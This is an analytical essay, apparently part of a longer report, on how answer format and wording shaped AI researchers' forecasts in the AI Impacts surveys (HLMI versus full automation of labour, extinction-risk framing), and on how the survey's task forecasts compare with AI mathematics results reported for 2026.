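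Readers may still misunderstand the dates when a report gives both. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* does so, but describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The survey told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption.

One objection to pooling is that it averages answers to two questions that may not be about the same thing. Adamczewski accepts that a purist could call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" when it depends so much on wording. He replies that Grace and colleagues already pool the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, so anyone who rejects pooling on principle should also reject the published HLMI date.

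That is a good answer to someone who objects to all pooling, but a weaker one to someone who objects only to this case. The two formats concern the same milestone, so if they give different dates, at least one is wrong, and averaging may cancel some of the error. If tasks and occupations are different milestones, 2047 and 2116 could both be reasonable, and the pooled date of 2073 would apply to neither. Pooling makes sense for readers who think that HLMI implies FAOL, as the definitions suggest. Other readers would do better with two dates and an explanation.

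Other forecasts are closer to the HLMI date than to the FAOL date. Grace and colleagues list several judgment-based forecasts, including those of the forecasting site Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, with median years from 2039 to 2060. By early 2025 the Metaculus date had moved from 2039 to 2031. The FAOL date and the pooled estimate are both later than all of these. But these forecasts concern general or transformative AI under various definitions, and none of them asked people to consider every occupation. If people give later dates for FAOL because they think about particular jobs, forecasts that don't prompt them to do so would agree with HLMI whether or not HLMI is the better estimate.

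### Changes between surveys

Changing the answer format moved the 50% year for HLMI by 17 years, more than the 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The 13-year shift can still be meaningful, because both surveys used both formats in equal parts. Any error from the format should therefore appear in both results and largely cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the estimated time until a 50% chance of HLMI fell from 29 to 17 years among people who named years, and from 46 to 34 years among people who gave probabilities. Both estimates fell by 12 years, one of which is the year that passed between the surveys, so the gap between the formats stayed at 17 years.

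Grace and colleagues also tested the shift among respondents who gave years. After they trimmed the most extreme answers, the average time to a 50% chance of HLMI had fallen by 12.5 years, with a 95% interval from 7.6 to 17.4 (p = 0.0001). The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, but this can't explain the change, because authors from the old and new venues gave HLMI dates only about three months apart. The new question order in 2023 is harder to rule out as a cause, since it may have made HLMI seem closer to some respondents.

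Researchers' expectations for nearer milestones changed much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, the predicted dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed researchers' views of the distant future more than their views of the next decade. Alternatively, people may be less sure of distant dates and so revise them more in response to the same news.

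AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024, which could show whether the trend continued. In October 2025 it described the results as "coming soon", but it does not appear to have published them since, so it is unknown whether the two effects recurred. Both appeared in each of the three earlier rounds, and the questions are almost the same every time, so it would be surprising if the effects had disappeared.

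### Wording effects on other questions

Wording also affected the 2023 survey's answers about extinction risk. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Another estimated the probability that this will happen because people cannot control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the broader event. As with HLMI and FAOL, the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. Naming a specific cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine.

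Karger and colleagues (2023) found a far larger effect, which Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, discusses in the organization's FAQ. They showed one group of respondents examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group gave probabilities of extinction nearly six orders of magnitude lower than people who were asked the usual kind of question. A difference of that size would turn 5% into roughly one in 10 million.

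Grace doubts that AI researchers' answers would drop sharply in the same way. Someone who believes the risk is one in a million but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0% or 1%, which makes the median of 5% hard to explain, along with the many answers of 10% or more. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable AI also gave probabilities similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who had not. If 5% were only a product of the question, one would expect further thought to lower the probabilities. Grace adds that she knows of only one study that has found the effect, and that the tiny probabilities would not necessarily be more reliable.

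The first two arguments are strong, but neither replaces an experiment on AI researchers. The third is weaker than it looks, because people who worry about AI are more likely to have thought about it.

For timelines, the finding matters most where the probabilities are small. It matters little for the date at which someone sees an even chance, since "1 in 2" and 50% are equally easy to write. But people who were asked for the probability of FAOL by given dates had median answers of 0%, 2% and 10%, and the fitting program extended those answers into the next century. If someone who answered 2% would have answered one in 10,000 on a different scale, the resulting 50% year could change a great deal.

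### The survey's milestones and what AI has done

The survey also produced forecasts for 39 narrower tasks, some of which can now be checked. In the aggregate forecast, all but six had at least a 50% chance of being feasible for a leading laboratory within ten years. Two mathematical tasks were among the most distant. VentureBeat lists 22 years (2045) for proving theorems good enough for top journals and 27 years (2050) for solving something like a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose those problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each.

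The full wording of the second task is stricter than its short name. The system is given a list of long-standing unsolved problems and must "solve one without more input from humans".

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. But the proof involved more human input than the survey's wording allows. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026)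 reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to a promising one, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

An earlier result fits the task better. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, by showing that their solutions can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), 10,000 autonomous AI agents directed by the company's mathematicians found the proof. OpenAI had assigned its agents all the open Millennium problems and a few others, which is very close to giving them a list of problems. The agents had an answer in about 88 hours.

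It is disputed whether the agents worked without further human input. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) recounts that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the problem for almost a year, partly with OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says that OpenAI started only after hearing about their work. He asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on their drafts and says he got no answer, although OpenAI told him that the model had not looked up user data. If the model learned from those drafts, the agents had help that the task excludes. Even so, the task was very probably feasible by late 2026, about 24 years before the survey's 50% year.

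The task of proving publishable theorems is harder to judge because it requires a system to work "routinely and autonomously" and to come up with the theorems as well as the proofs. Williams reports that OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, which suggests that proving theorems has become routine, but solving problems people have already posed is only half of the task.

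AI researcher is a useful comparison because it is a whole job, and the survey put its automation more than 27 years away. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) concludes that the leading companies are close to handing over the execution of their research to AI, including most of the coding. In November 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 5.7 workdays of AI agents' effort for each workday of human labor. Anthropic estimates that AI has at least a collaborator's role (level three on a scale where level five is full autonomy) in more than 90% of the work. So AI now does much of the job's work, but it has not replaced the people who do the job. Someone who thinks a job is more than its tasks would expect this stage, but it offers much less support for the idea that the rest of the job will take until the 2050s.

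### What early successes can show

The published dates for tasks combine the two answer formats, so they don't show which format did better. As a rough estimate, if the format affected the Millennium task in the same proportion as HLMI, people who named years would have given the task a 50% chance of success within about 19 years, and people who gave probabilities, within about 38 years. Gamma curves with the shape used earlier for the typical HLMI answers then imply a chance of success within three years of about 5% for the first group and 2% for the second.

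The early success therefore favors the fixed-probabilities format by a factor of a little under three. It would have surprised both groups, and their shared error matters more here than the format. More successes in mathematics would add less evidence than they seem to, because they would probably all result from the same improvement in AI's mathematical ability.

Judging the survey by milestones like these also introduces a bias, because by 2026 a task with a 50% year of 2050 can have come early but can't yet be late. Even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, a few distant tasks would arrive decades before their 50% years, and those would be the only distant tasks that could be scored yet. For example, if AI still can't install the electrical wiring in a house, that can't count against a forecast of rapid progress until 2040, the task's 50% year.

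A fairer test would include every task, whether or not AI can do it. Researchers could add up the probabilities that respondents gave to all 39 tasks for a given year and compare the total with the number of tasks that had become feasible by then. Each task received about 250 estimates, split between the formats, and AI Impacts has published the anonymized answers, so researchers could score the two formats separately.

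Forecasts from an earlier round of the survey were more accurate. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 milestone forecasts with events about six years later and judged them "just right" overall. Both AI researchers and other forecasters were much less accurate about mathematics in 2026. Williams reports that superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting competitions, gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Prediction markets also gave low odds to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

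These misses suggest that AI has progressed faster in mathematics than informed people expected, which is a reason to move the survey's dates for such tasks earlier. They are weaker evidence about how far to move those dates, because a single burst of progress can make many forecasts wrong at once, and the results Williams describes came over only about six months.

The successes in mathematics also don't settle when HLMI or FAOL will arrive. In the survey, the 50% year for the Millennium task was three years later than the one for HLMI. The two dates don't strictly contradict each other, since machines could surpass people at every job people can do and still fail at problems that nobody has solved. But AI has now reached the Millennium milestone without reaching HLMI, which researchers had placed earlier. Williams raises the possibility that the ability to prove the Riemann hypothesis doesn't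 carry over far beyond abstract fields like mathematics and coding, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. HLMI and FAOL both depend on when machines can do the last remaining tasks and jobs, and a success in AI's strongest field is little evidence of when that will be.
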